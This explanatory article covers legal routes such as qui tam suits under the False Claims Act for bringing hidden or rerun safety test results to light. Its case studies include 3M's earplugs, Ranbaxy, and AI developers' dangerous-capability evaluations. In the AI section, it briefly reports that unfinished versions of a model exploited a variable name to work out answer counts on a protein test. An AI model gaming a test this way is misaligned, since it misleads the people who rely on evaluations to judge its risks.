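# Legal routes for disclosing internal test results that contradict a developer's public safety claims

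## What does it mean for test results to contradict a safety claim?

A company's internal test results contradict its safety claim when a reasonable reader of the claim who hasn't seen the results would come away with a false belief. The claim may be made to customers, regulators or the public, about products such as medicines, cars, protective equipment or software. Outsiders seldom find the results on their own because the company ran the tests and keeps the files, but legal process can force the company to disclose them. For example, an employee or a competitor may sue under the False Claims Act, the US statute that makes a person liable for knowingly submitting false claims for federal money. The government may take over the suit, and a judge may order the company to produce its records.

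The problem has a long history. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, cites Merck, which obscured worrying heart data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and asbestos and energy companies whose own research contradicted their public assurances. AI developers now make safety claims too, based largely on tests they run and write up themselves.

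### Five kinds of conduct

"Hiding test results" can mean any of these:

1. A result never reported: a helmet maker's laboratory finds that the shell cracks in the cold, and the finding stays in a drawer.
2. A test stopped and rerun until it passes: a drug batch fails its purity test, so the laboratory keeps testing it and files the first pass.
3. Data dropped from the analysis: a trial's injury rate looks low because an analyst removed the patients who fell ill in the last month.
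4. Samples or results relabelled: a laboratory shoots at a new vest and enters the score under the serial number of a worn one.
5. Results invented: a technician writes down a reading for a test that nobody ran.

An invented or relabelled result is false, and anyone who obtains the laboratory's log can show that it is. A company can also deceive while publishing only true figures, by withholding a result, rerunning a test or dropping data. Nobody can detect this without comparing the published figures with the full set.

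The drug industry calls the rerun problem "testing into compliance". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) defines an out-of-specification result as one that falls outside a drug's acceptance criteria. Testing into compliance means answering such a result only with more tests until one passes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006). Suppose a bad batch has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test by luck. After ten tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the certificate for that pass is genuine. The FDA objected to retesting without a proper investigation, so a laboratory that finds a broken instrument and then repeats the test has done nothing wrong. BioPharm International attributes the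 misuse of retesting partly to unethical efforts to save batches and partly to poor training in mathematics, so intent shouldn't be inferred from the conduct alone.

Real cases don't always fit neatly into one category. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls up while it ran. The readings were real but didn't reflect how much the cars polluted in normal driving, which is probably closest to relabelling.

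### A duty to disclose and a duty not to mislead

A duty to disclose obliges a company to report a fact even if it has said nothing on the subject. For example, Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company that registers securities for sale liable if its registration statement omits a material fact that the law requires it to include. A fact is material, roughly, if it could matter to the decision at hand. A duty not to mislead applies only when the company speaks, and requires it to add whatever its statement needs in order not to mislead.

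The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) depended on this difference. Macquarie owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016, a United Nations shipping body adopted a rule that capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the No. 6 market had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued over the silence and argued that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the trend.

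The Court held unanimously that a breach of that regulation was not enough. Moab had sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court quoted one of its False Claims Act cases to define half-truths as representations that "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out a critical qualification. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. If Macquarie had listed the regulations that might hurt its storage business but left out the sulphur cap, Moab would have had a half-truth to sue over.

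The ruling covers private suits under one securities rule, and other laws draw the distinction differently. Still, the distinction matters most where testing is voluntary. If no statute requires a developer to run or report a test, the developer has no duty to disclose the result, and a case has to be based on what the developer chose to say. Much AI safety testing is voluntary, although some recent laws require reports.

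The more a developer publishes about its dangerous-capability tests, the more statements a plaintiff can compare with its internal files. Awkwardly, this favors developers that publish nothing. Developers already differ in how much they publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) studied three of the more detailed AI safety reports from spring 2025 and noted that some other companies had released no report for their flagship models.

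### Disclosure to whom?

When people say that test results "came out", they may mean that the results reached a government agency, a court, or the public. Most legal routes secure disclosure only to the agency.

The earplug case against 3M shows how disclosure to the government can differ from disclosure to the public. In 2016, a whistleblower filed a lawsuit alleging that 3M had knowingly sold earplugs to the US military without disclosing defects that hampered them. Hearing Health Matters reported that unsealed court records identified the whistleblower as Moldex-Metric, another maker of hearing protection. The Department of Justice's *3M Company Agrees to Pay $9.1 Million to Resolve Allegations* announced a settlement in 2018. For up to two years, the government and the court knew about the allegations while the people wearing the earplugs could not read the complaint. The settlement announcement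 then gave the public the allegations but not the test reports.

A court can also know more than the public does. During discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can compel the other to produce documents and testimony, a company may have to give its opponent the raw test files. A protective order can then bar the opponent from showing them to anyone else.

Even without a lawsuit, an AI developer can truthfully claim to have disclosed a test result that no customer has seen. Reed and colleagues observe that several developers already share details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. For sensitive details, such as those that might help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues recommend, with good reason, that the developer give them to an independent body and print that body's statement in its report.

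### How AI developers test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm or cause it on its own. Developers describe their tests and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. A system card is based on the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

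The developer picks a threat, finds or writes tasks to represent it, decides what score would be worrying, and runs the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a full example for biology. OpenAI is concerned that a model could coach a novice through laboratory work, so it uses four tests of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, each with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts perform. One test has 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and its threshold is 54%, the level of an 80th-percentile expert among 19 scientists with PhDs. Astra scored 41.36% on that test. OpenAI counted it as above the threshold on the other three, and decided to treat the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which calls for extra safeguards.

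OpenAI set these thresholds itself, so a score above one of them does not by itself break the law, though it may well make a public statement untrue.

### Why two honest runs can differ

A test score depends on the set-up as well as the model, and changing the set-up can change the score a lot. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, showed this in 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model ran in software that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results from two runs, neither of which involved cheating. The model scored 62.7% in the standard testing software and 99.9% in an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps.

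A test result can mislead when people quote it without its set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, and the older model's 7.8%, scored with the standard software. Both numbers were accurate, but comparing them without mentioning this difference was misleading, and TNW had done so in its own launch coverage.

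Question format can also affect test results. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling and so concealed a real gain in ability.

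Allowing more attempts also raises scores if one success is enough. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with a hypothetical model that scores 47% in the standard set-up, 53% with extra supporting software, and 64% with that software, more computing time and the best of five attempts.

It also matters which version of a model the developer tested. Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests, and tests normally count a refusal as a wrong answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge with a threshold of 80%, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if refusals count as successes, so whether it crossed the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse. In Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus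 5 fell well short of running a campaign by itself, and the fully trained model refused. But helpful-only versions don't reliably score higher. On one protein-prediction test, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. A released model may also come in more than one form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards.

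Some test runs are invalid. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because unfinished versions of Astra had used a variable name containing "single_true" to work out how many right answers each question had. A developer has good reason to discard a score inflated by such a leak.

For all these reasons, an unreported result is not by itself proof of deception. Readers could judge better if developers listed the variations they had tried. McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard under which developers would report results under major alternative conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that they ran no such tests. Reed and colleagues compared the three reports from spring 2025, which all predate the standard, with it and found that none gave full details of the methods the developer had used to draw out the model's abilities.

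### A hypothetical: 12%, 20% and 31%

Suppose a developer's safety framework sets a threshold of 20% success on a test of a dangerous capability. The system card for its new model reports 12%. Before publication, an internal team had run the same model on the same tasks with better tools, and the model had succeeded on 31%. The developer left that run out of the card.

Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If the test has 100 tasks and the model's true success rate is 12%, about 19 runs in 20 will score between 6% and 18%. But the difference could still have an innocent explanation. The better tools may be ones that no outsider could obtain or build, or they may have leaked answers. The team may also have allowed three tries per task where the published run allowed one. That alone could raise the score from 12% to as much as 32%, because the chance of at least one success in three independent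 tries is 1 − 0.88³, or about 0.32.

If none of these applies, and no law required the developer to report the run, it had no duty to disclose the result it withheld. The legal analysis then depends heavily on the card's wording. "We did not test the model with stronger tools" would be false. "Our testing shows that the model remains below our threshold" seems to be a half-truth, because one test did have that outcome but readers will assume that no other test came out differently. "The model scored 12% with basic tools" is harder to challenge, because it makes clear how little the figure covers. If the card had never mentioned the test at all, leaving out the 31% result would be a pure omission.

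A general caution might help the developer somewhat. For example, OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its evaluations give a lower bound on capability and that different supporting software could bring out more. But such a warning could mislead readers if the developer's own tests have already shown that better tools raise the score.

An outsider would need several pieces of information to tell an honest omission from a dishonest one: the date and exact set-up of the second run, the names of the people who saw the 31% result before publication, and any message in which one of them explained why it should stay out of the card. All of that is on the developer's servers.

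## How does a qui tam case bring test data to light?

A qui tam suit can get a company's internal test records to the government. A private person, the relator, brings the suit under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf in return for a share of the recovery. Relators are often employees who have seen the records, but a competitor can also sue, as Moldex-Metric did over 3M's earplugs. Whether the public sees the records depends on how far the case gets, and many cases end too early.

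In a hypothetical case, a company sells the Department of Veterans Affairs $5 million worth of respirator filters under a contract that requires every batch to pass a leak test. Batches worth $1 million fail. The laboratory retests them until each one passes, and the company ships them with the passing certificates and sends 40 invoices for them. A laboratory technician keeps a copy of the full test log.

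### What the relator has to prove

Besides producing the log, the technician has to show that the company asked for federal money and that the request was false or misleading. If the company had sold the filters only to private buyers, hiding the failures might have broken other laws but not the False Claims Act.

The link to federal money can be indirect, because the Act also covers anyone who causes someone else to submit a false claim. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, describes a February 2026 settlement in which two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over test results they had sent to the Ohio Department of Transportation for federally funded roads. The Justice Department alleged that for more than a decade the companies had repeatedly skipped required tests of their asphalt mixes and submitted data copied from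 earlier reports.

A fraud claim is weaker when it rests on a promise than when it rests on a statement about what has already happened. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the city of Detroit in a suit over its transport service for disabled people. The court held that the city's agreement to comply with federal rules was a promise about the future, which couldn't support a claim of fraud. A claim based on "We will test every batch" might fail for the same reason, but "This batch passed" is a statement of fact that the technician can compare with the log.

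The falsehood must also be material, which *31 U.S.C. §§ 3729-3733* defines as having "a natural tendency to influence" a payment or being capable of influencing one. Courts have applied this definition strictly since the Supreme Court's *Escobar* decision in 2016.

Finally, the company must have known that the claim was false, or recklessly disregarded a substantial risk that it was. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the defendant actually believed. A defendant that believed it was breaking the rules can't escape liability by later finding a reasonable reading that would have made its conduct legal. Suppose the filter company's lawyers argue that "pass a leak test" could mean passing on the fifth try. That may be a fair reading of the contract, but it won't help much if the laboratory manager had written in an email that Veterans Affairs would reject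 the batches if it saw the log.

In 2026, the Fourth Circuit applied the *SuperValu* standard to Forest Laboratories, a drug manufacturer that had to report its lowest prices to Medicaid. Forest had asked the federal agency in charge to change a rule so that it wouldn't have to combine the discounts on a single drug. The agency declined, and Forest allegedly still didn't combine them. The court held that this correspondence supported an inference that Forest knew its reported prices might be false, and it revived the suit. So a relator needs the company's messages as well as its data, but a laboratory employee may have only the data.

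### What the company pays and what the relator gets

Under the U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020), a company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation. The base penalty is $5,000 to $10,000, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled both figures. Congress raised the multiple from two to three in 1986, according to the Justice Department's *FCA Primer* (2011). If a court counts the full price of the failed batches as the loss, the filter company owes $3 million, plus at least $200,000 in penalties for its 40 invoices, based on the unadjusted minimum.

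Penalties can matter more than damages when a company submits many small claims. In the *SuperValu* case, a jury later found that the supermarket chain had knowingly submitted false prescription claims but that the relators hadn't proved any loss to the government. Bott (2026) reported in *7th Circ. Mulls FCA Penalties For SuperValu Without Damages* that an appeals court heard argument in November 2026 on whether the chain could still owe billions of dollars in penalties. One judge called the possible sum "mind-boggling". The Justice Department has long avoided seeking penalties in settlements, to encourage companies to cooperate, but Gibson Dunn notes that it included them in an April 2026 settlement over a contractor's diversity programmes.

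The relator receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. If the filter company settled for $2 million, the technician would get $300,000 to $500,000 with the government's help or $500,000 to $600,000 without it. The company also pays her reasonable legal fees.

A court may reduce the share of a relator who planned and started the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for a role in it gets nothing. A relator can also get nothing if the government settles claims different from the ones she made. In a 2026 Fifth Circuit case, a convoy driver had accused the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root of several kinds of misconduct in Iraq. The government settled different claims against the company for more than $13 million, and the driver received neither a share nor his legal fees.

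### The complaint under seal

The technician files her complaint with the court under seal. Under section 3730 of the U.S. Code, it stays sealed for at least 60 days, and the company doesn't get a copy until the judge orders it. The technician must also give the government a written disclosure of substantially all the material evidence she has, which here means the log. At this point the government has the test data, and the company may not know that the suit exists.

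The whistleblower's written disclosure goes to the government, not into the court's file, so unsealing the complaint later doesn't release it. The complaint may quote the test log or attach a few pages of it, but the public probably won't see the rest.

The government can ask the judge for more time if it has good cause, and can support the request with papers that only the judge sees. The statute doesn't limit the number of extensions, so the seal can last for years. A decent argument for this secrecy is that a company that doesn't know about a suit has less reason to destroy records or coach witnesses. But hospital staff keep wearing the filters in the meantime, and the seal prevents the technician from telling them about her suit.

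In May 2026, the Justice Department promised to review certain new suits faster. Gibson Dunn describes a memorandum under which officials should finish these reviews within 60 days where practicable, and within 120 days in any event. The memorandum covers fraud on benefit programmes that states run with federal money, so a suit over defective equipment probably wouldn't qualify. Gibson Dunn says other investigations may take even longer because the same lawyers have to meet the new deadlines.

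### How the government gets the rest of the records

While the complaint is under seal, the Justice Department can send the company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony. The department doesn't have to join the lawsuit first. The demand could produce records the technician never had, such as the manager's emails and the logs from other laboratories. The company also learns from the demand that someone is investigating.

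The technician who started the investigation may not see what the company hands over. The Department can share the material with a relator if it decides the investigation requires sharing it. According to Gibson Dunn, the Department and relators' lawyers have long disagreed about how broadly this permission applies.

Companies can also volunteer their test data. A court may reduce the damages if a company gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days of obtaining the information and then cooperates fully. Information provided this way is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. This arrangement is sensible if the aim is to recover money, but it doesn't help people who use the product, such as a nurse who wants to know whether her filter leaks.

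### Suits that come too late

Once the technician has filed, nobody except the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts. This first-to-file bar blocks even a colleague with better records. The colleague may not know she is too late, because the earlier complaint is under seal.

The public-disclosure bar stops many suits based on information that is already out. A court must dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have appeared in:

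- a federal hearing in which the government or its agent is a party;
- a congressional or other federal report, hearing, audit or investigation;
- the news media.

The government can prevent dismissal under the public disclosure bar by opposing it. A relator can also avoid the bar by qualifying as an "original source". To qualify, the relator must either have told the government before the information became public, or have independent knowledge that materially adds to the public account and give it to the government before suing.

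Suppose the technician gives the log to a newspaper, which prints the results, and she sues a month later. She then has to show that she knows something important that wasn't in the article. If she had gone to the government before the article appeared, she would count as an original source without having to show this. The rule is meant to stop people from suing over what they only read in the newspaper, but it also gives an employee with real evidence a strong financial reason to keep it from the press.

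### Intervention, refusal and dismissal

When the investigation ends, the government chooses whether to intervene. If it does, it runs the case. The relator remains a party, but the judge can limit her witnesses and questions if the government shows that her full participation would interfere with its case. If the government declines, she may continue alone. The government can still ask for copies of the court papers and deposition transcripts, and it can join later if it has good cause.

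The government can also intervene to seek dismissal of the case, even if it declined to take part at the beginning, as the Supreme Court held in *Polansky* (2023). The relator is entitled to notice and a chance to be heard, but she cannot veto the dismissal.

In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Judge Willett (2026) applied this rule to a suit about test data. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. She reported problems to her supervisors and then to the FDA, and Ventavia fired her the same day. Her later complaint alleged, among other things, that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data and omitted serious adverse events.

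The government declined to intervene, so Jackson pursued the case alone. The district judge dismissed her claims but then let her add a new theory, that fraud had induced the government to buy the vaccine. The government then intervened and asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would impose heavy discovery burdens on federal agencies. The judge agreed, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in November 2026.

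No trial compared Jackson's allegations with Pfizer's records, so the dismissal is poor evidence about the quality of the data. But it shows that a relator can lose access to a company's files because the government doesn't want the case to continue. That risk is probably greatest when the government approved or promoted the product, since the records might embarrass the agency as well as the company.

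### Unsealing, discovery and protective orders

If the government declines, as it did with Jackson, the judge unseals the complaint, so the company receives it and the public can read the allegations. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, and the relator then has to show that her complaint states who made which false statement, when, and how. She needs these details before discovery starts, so someone who merely suspects that a company is hiding bad test results can't sue first and use discovery to find out.

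If the complaint survives, the technician can demand the full test records and question the people who made them. This may be the first time she sees the manager's emails. The judge can pause her discovery for 60 days, and then for longer, if the government shows in private that her requests would interfere with a related investigation.

The company will normally ask for a protective order, arguing that test methods and product designs are trade secrets. Some records may still become public if a party files them in support of a motion, but judges can seal those filings too.

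This stage can last many years. Arnold & Porter's *A Large Evidentiary Hole* (2026) describes a suit against Janssen Biotech, with a docket number from 2016, over free services to doctors' practices. In September 2026, a judge ruled for the company without a trial because the relator lacked evidence that the services were illegal or that the company had knowingly broken the law.

### Settlement or trial

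A settlement usually ends the inquiry into the test results. The company pays, often without admitting liability, and the public learns little more than the allegations, as with 3M's earplugs. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* states that, except where indicated, the claims in the matters it covers are "allegations only". Section 3730 doesn't require anyone to publish the evidence. If the relator objects to the government's settlement, the judge must hold a hearing on whether the settlement is fair, but may hold the hearing in private for good cause.

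The company can't end the suit just by paying the technician to drop it, because the statute requires the court and the Attorney General to consent to a dismissal in writing and give their reasons. This requirement protects the government's money but not the public's interest in the log, since officials can approve a settlement that leaves every test record in a confidential file.

A trial is much better for disclosure. Lawyers read the records aloud, witnesses explain them under oath, and reporters can attend, unless the judge closes part of the trial to protect trade secrets. But trials are expensive for both sides, and a company with damaging test results has an extra reason to settle first.

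### How often do these suits succeed?

In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, settlements and judgments under the Act totaled more than $6.8 billion and relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits, both records. The Justice Department attributes more than $5.3 billion of the money to qui tam suits, including suits from earlier years. It also opened 401 investigations of its own. Qui tam filings have continued to rise, and Gibson Dunn puts them at more than 780 in the first half of fiscal 2026.

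These totals overstate how much the Act reveals about product tests. Health care accounts for more than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion, and many of those cases concern billing and kickbacks. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports just over $600 million from cases related to the Department of Defense. Many relators aren't insiders. According to the Justice Department, "data miners", who search public data for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45% of all qui tam suits since fiscal 2024. If that share held in fiscal 2025, other relators filed about 700 suits that year.

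Some of the money may never be collected, either. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still on appeal, among them one of about $1.6 billion against Janssen Pharmaceuticals, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Without that case, the total would be about $5.2 billion.

The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give the share of suits in which it intervened or the share that relators won after it declined, so nobody can calculate a relator's odds from it. Results vary widely when the government declines. Relators won the $1.6 billion judgment at trial without the government, while Jackson's suit recovered nothing. A relator who continues alone gets a larger percentage of any recovery but has to pay for years of litigation first, and may have to pay the company's legal fees if the court finds the suit clearly frivolous.

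### Is it constitutional for private people to sue for the government?

Some judges doubt that Congress can give relators this power. Article II of the Constitution vests executive power in the President, requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and sets out how the government appoints its officers. Challengers argue that a relator exercises executive power without an appointment or enough supervision.

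The leading case began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, accused Florida Medical Associates of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes. The government declined to intervene, and she continued alone. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lives To Fight Another Day* explains that under Supreme Court precedent, an officer exercises significant authority under federal law and holds a continuing position. In 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle found that relators meet both conditions and dismissed the suit because nobody had properly appointed Zafirov.

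The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. It held that a relator doesn't occupy a continuing position, which was enough to decide the appeal. According to National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026), the court reasoned that the role lasts for one case, belongs to one person, and carries no salary, only a possible share of the proceeds. The court sent the case back to the district court to consider the other two arguments, which concern the President's executive power and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

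Those arguments seem harder to answer. A relator may hold no office and still exercise too much of the government's power, and Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) stresses that the court didn't decide whether the executive keeps enough control over relators. The best reply puts relators in an awkward position, because it relies on the government's power to step in and dismiss their cases, as it did with Jackson's. Holland & Knight's *Tick Tock* reports that courts upholding the Act have relied partly on this power.

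According to Chenery's *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit's ruling matches those of every other federal appeals court to have considered the issue. But the law firm Ropes & Gray counted two Fifth Circuit judges who had called for their court to reconsider. Then, in November, Willett wrote a separate opinion in Jackson's case, which didn't change the outcome. *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, quotes him asking whether Congress can "deputize private citizens" to bring the nation's claims outside the government's control. Three Supreme Court justices have also raised doubts, although the Court recently declined to hear a case on the question.

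Crowell & Moring's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* listed the Janssen appeal as pending in the Third Circuit in October 2026. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that Judge Cindy Chung asked the challengers why they had attacked all qui tam suits and not just those, like Janssen, that a relator pursues alone. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, but if the court barred only suits that relators pursue alone, the technician could still file her complaint and give the government her log. If the government then declined to intervene, her case would end before she could demand the company's records.

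## Which cases exposed hidden or discarded test results?

Relators have sued companies under the False Claims Act for allegedly hiding test results for earplugs, generic drugs, bulletproof vests and army uniforms. The government recovered money in all four cases, but the public learned much more about the tests in some than in others. The earplug records came out mainly because injured soldiers later sued 3M.

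### 3M's earplugs

The Combat Arms earplug had two ends, each with three soft cones, called flanges, that sealed the ear canal. The olive end blocked as much noise as possible. The yellow end held a filter that let the wearer hear speech but blocked sudden loud noises such as gunfire. Aearo Technologies, which 3M later bought, started selling the plug in 1999.

Judge Casey Rodgers set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* (2020). The trouble began in April 1999, when Doug Ohlin, who managed the military's hearing conservation programme, told Aearo that its samples were too long for the army's standard earplug case. They also stuck out too far to wear with a Kevlar helmet, which he called a "show stopper". Aearo redesigned the plug without instructions on how to shorten it, and Ohlin accepted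 the new samples the next month. The army never wrote a specification for the plug. The first official order followed in July.

Aearo didn't begin the most important test until about five months after that order. Federal rules require manufacturers to label hearing protection with a noise reduction rating, measured in decibels by a standard procedure. A plug that cuts noise by 10 decibels lets through a tenth of the sound's power, and one that cuts it by 20 lets through a hundredth. *3M Defective Ear Plug Lawsuit Complaint* (2019) alleges that the military's purchasing documents required the same procedure, as well as plugs free of defects that would "impair their serviceability".

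The *Master Long Form Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2019) against 3M alleges that Aearo used its own laboratory in Indianapolis instead of an independent one. Testing began there in December 1999 or January 2000. The early results were poor, and Aearo stopped the test before finishing it.

Aearo then retested the olive end, fitting the plug differently. The shortened plug didn't go far enough into some people's ears, so the testers folded back the flanges on the opposite end to let the olive end go in deeper, and the rating went up. According to the law blog Legal Examiner, Aearo knew that a poor fit had also lowered the yellow end's score but never retested that end. The plaintiff in *Lynch v. 3M Company* (2019) alleged that the secret change in fitting had raised the rating enough for the company to win the military's bid.

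The retest would have been reasonable if the company had also told soldiers to fold the flanges. A rating measured with a good fit is accurate for anyone who fits the plug the same way. But a soldier who inserts the plug without folding the flanges may get less protection than the label states and may not notice when the plug works loose. Bloomberg Government's *3M Officials Say Troops Didn’t Need to Know Proper Use of Plugs* covered the company's testimony on this point.

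3M has always denied the allegations. Lawyers on its side later argued that the military and independent laboratories had tested the plug extensively and found that it worked, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had built their case around one internal report. That would be a good answer if those tests used ordinary soldiers who fitted the plugs as they normally would, but it wouldn't explain why Aearo kept its own poor result from the military.

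#### How a competitor got the evidence

Moldex-Metric, the rival manufacturer that brought the qui tam suit, had a long history of litigation with 3M but no employees inside Aearo's laboratory. According to Lawsuit Information Center's *Combat Arms Earplugs Lawsuits*, 3M accused Moldex of infringing its earplug patents, and Moldex countersued and raised the failed safety tests.

The dates suggest that this litigation produced much of the evidence. The 2019 complaint cites testimony that 3M employees, including the manager of the Indianapolis laboratory and one of its technicians, gave in April 2013 and October 2015. Moldex did not file its qui tam suit until 12 May 2016, so the testimony probably came from the earlier disputes. If so, 3M may have exposed its test records by trying to enforce its patents.

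#### The $9.1 million settlement

Moldex alleged that the plug could loosen without the user noticing, that the company's testing didn't follow the accepted standards, and that the rating on the packaging was wrong. The government's claims were narrower. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2018), the Justice Department contended that 3M and Aearo had known that the plug was too short for some users and hadn't told the government. The conduct covered by the settlement didn't include the stopped test or the changed fitting method.

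3M paid $9.1 million, including $4.56 million in restitution, over its sales to the military from 2006 to 2015. Moldex received 21% of the $9.1 million, or $1,911,000, and 3M paid another $645,000 towards Moldex's legal costs. The parties agreed that the government could publish the agreement, but it contains no test data.

None of the settlement money went to people with damaged hearing. The U.S. Army notified service members of this and explained that they would have to sue 3M privately. They could still do so because the settlement didn't release 3M from liability for personal injury.

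#### How the records became public

Hundreds of thousands of people brought claims after the 2018 settlement, according to the legal blog Product Law Perspective. In April 2019, a panel of judges sent all the federal cases to Judge Rodgers in Florida, where the plaintiffs could seek evidence from the company through discovery.

At first, the public couldn't read most of what they found. The public copy of the September 2019 complaint lists 3M's witnesses and the dates of their testimony, but the testimony itself is blanked out. The section on the January 2000 tests also starts with a blank. Readers could learn that Aearo had tested the plug, but not what the laboratory had found.

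More evidence came out in April 2020, when both sides filed briefs on 3M's main defence, the government-contractor defence. It can protect a company that builds equipment to the government's own design. The plaintiffs cited testimony from Elliott Berger, the scientist who ran the Indianapolis laboratory, to show that the army hadn't designed the plug. Rodgers agreed in July 2020 that 3M lacked the evidence for this defence. If she had ruled for 3M, many of the claims might have ended before a jury saw any of the test records.

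The plaintiffs won large verdicts in three of the first four test cases. 3M's attempt to resolve the claims through the bankruptcy courts stalled, and Rodgers ordered its chief executive to come to Florida for settlement talks. Fortune (2023) reported in August that 3M had agreed to pay more than $5 billion. The final settlement was about $6 billion, more than 600 times what 3M had paid the government.

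The first sum covers what the military lost on a cheap product, while the second covers injuries to a very large number of people. The difference still helps explain why the private suits revealed more. The plaintiffs' lawyers had billions of dollars at stake, so they could afford years of discovery and several trials. Even so, it took about 20 years for the public to learn how Aearo had tested the plug.

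### Ranbaxy's drug records

Ranbaxy was an Indian drug company whose products included a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Dinesh Thakur, a director and global head of research information and portfolio management there, found that the company had fabricated data. His job probably gave him access to data on many drugs. Business Standard reported that management learned of these widespread problems. Thakur took his findings to the FDA and filed a qui tam suit.

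Some of the most important records concerned stability tests. A manufacturer stores samples of a drug and tests them at set intervals to check that the drug keeps its strength and purity until its expiry date. If a drug on the market fails, the manufacturer must alert the FDA. A company can get around this system by skipping a test, falsifying its date, or failing to report a bad result.

*Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, a law firm's summary of the Justice Department's announcement, reports that Ranbaxy admitted to incomplete testing records, an inadequate stability programme and a failure to send alerts for drugs that broke down too quickly. The company kept distributing an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed its stability test, and waited several months before recalling a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain.

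The FDA acted well before the court case ended. In 2008, it banned Ranbaxy from selling about 30 drugs in the United States because of manufacturing problems. In 2009, it accused the company of falsifying data and test results in drug applications, and stopped reviewing applications for drugs made at one of Ranbaxy's Indian plants. Ranbaxy agreed to a court order in 2012 (Skadden, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013).

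Thakur still needed a link to federal money, and Ranbaxy sold mostly to private buyers. The law-firm article *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* explains the theory that supplied this link. Medicare and Medicaid pay for drugs that meet the terms the FDA approved. Ranbaxy allegedly made drugs that didn't, and so caused pharmacies and others to send the government false claims.

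Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013. Three were for adulterated drugs and four were for false statements to the FDA, according to International Business Times. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) lists a $150 million criminal fine and forfeiture and a $350 million civil settlement. The resolution was the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer at the time.

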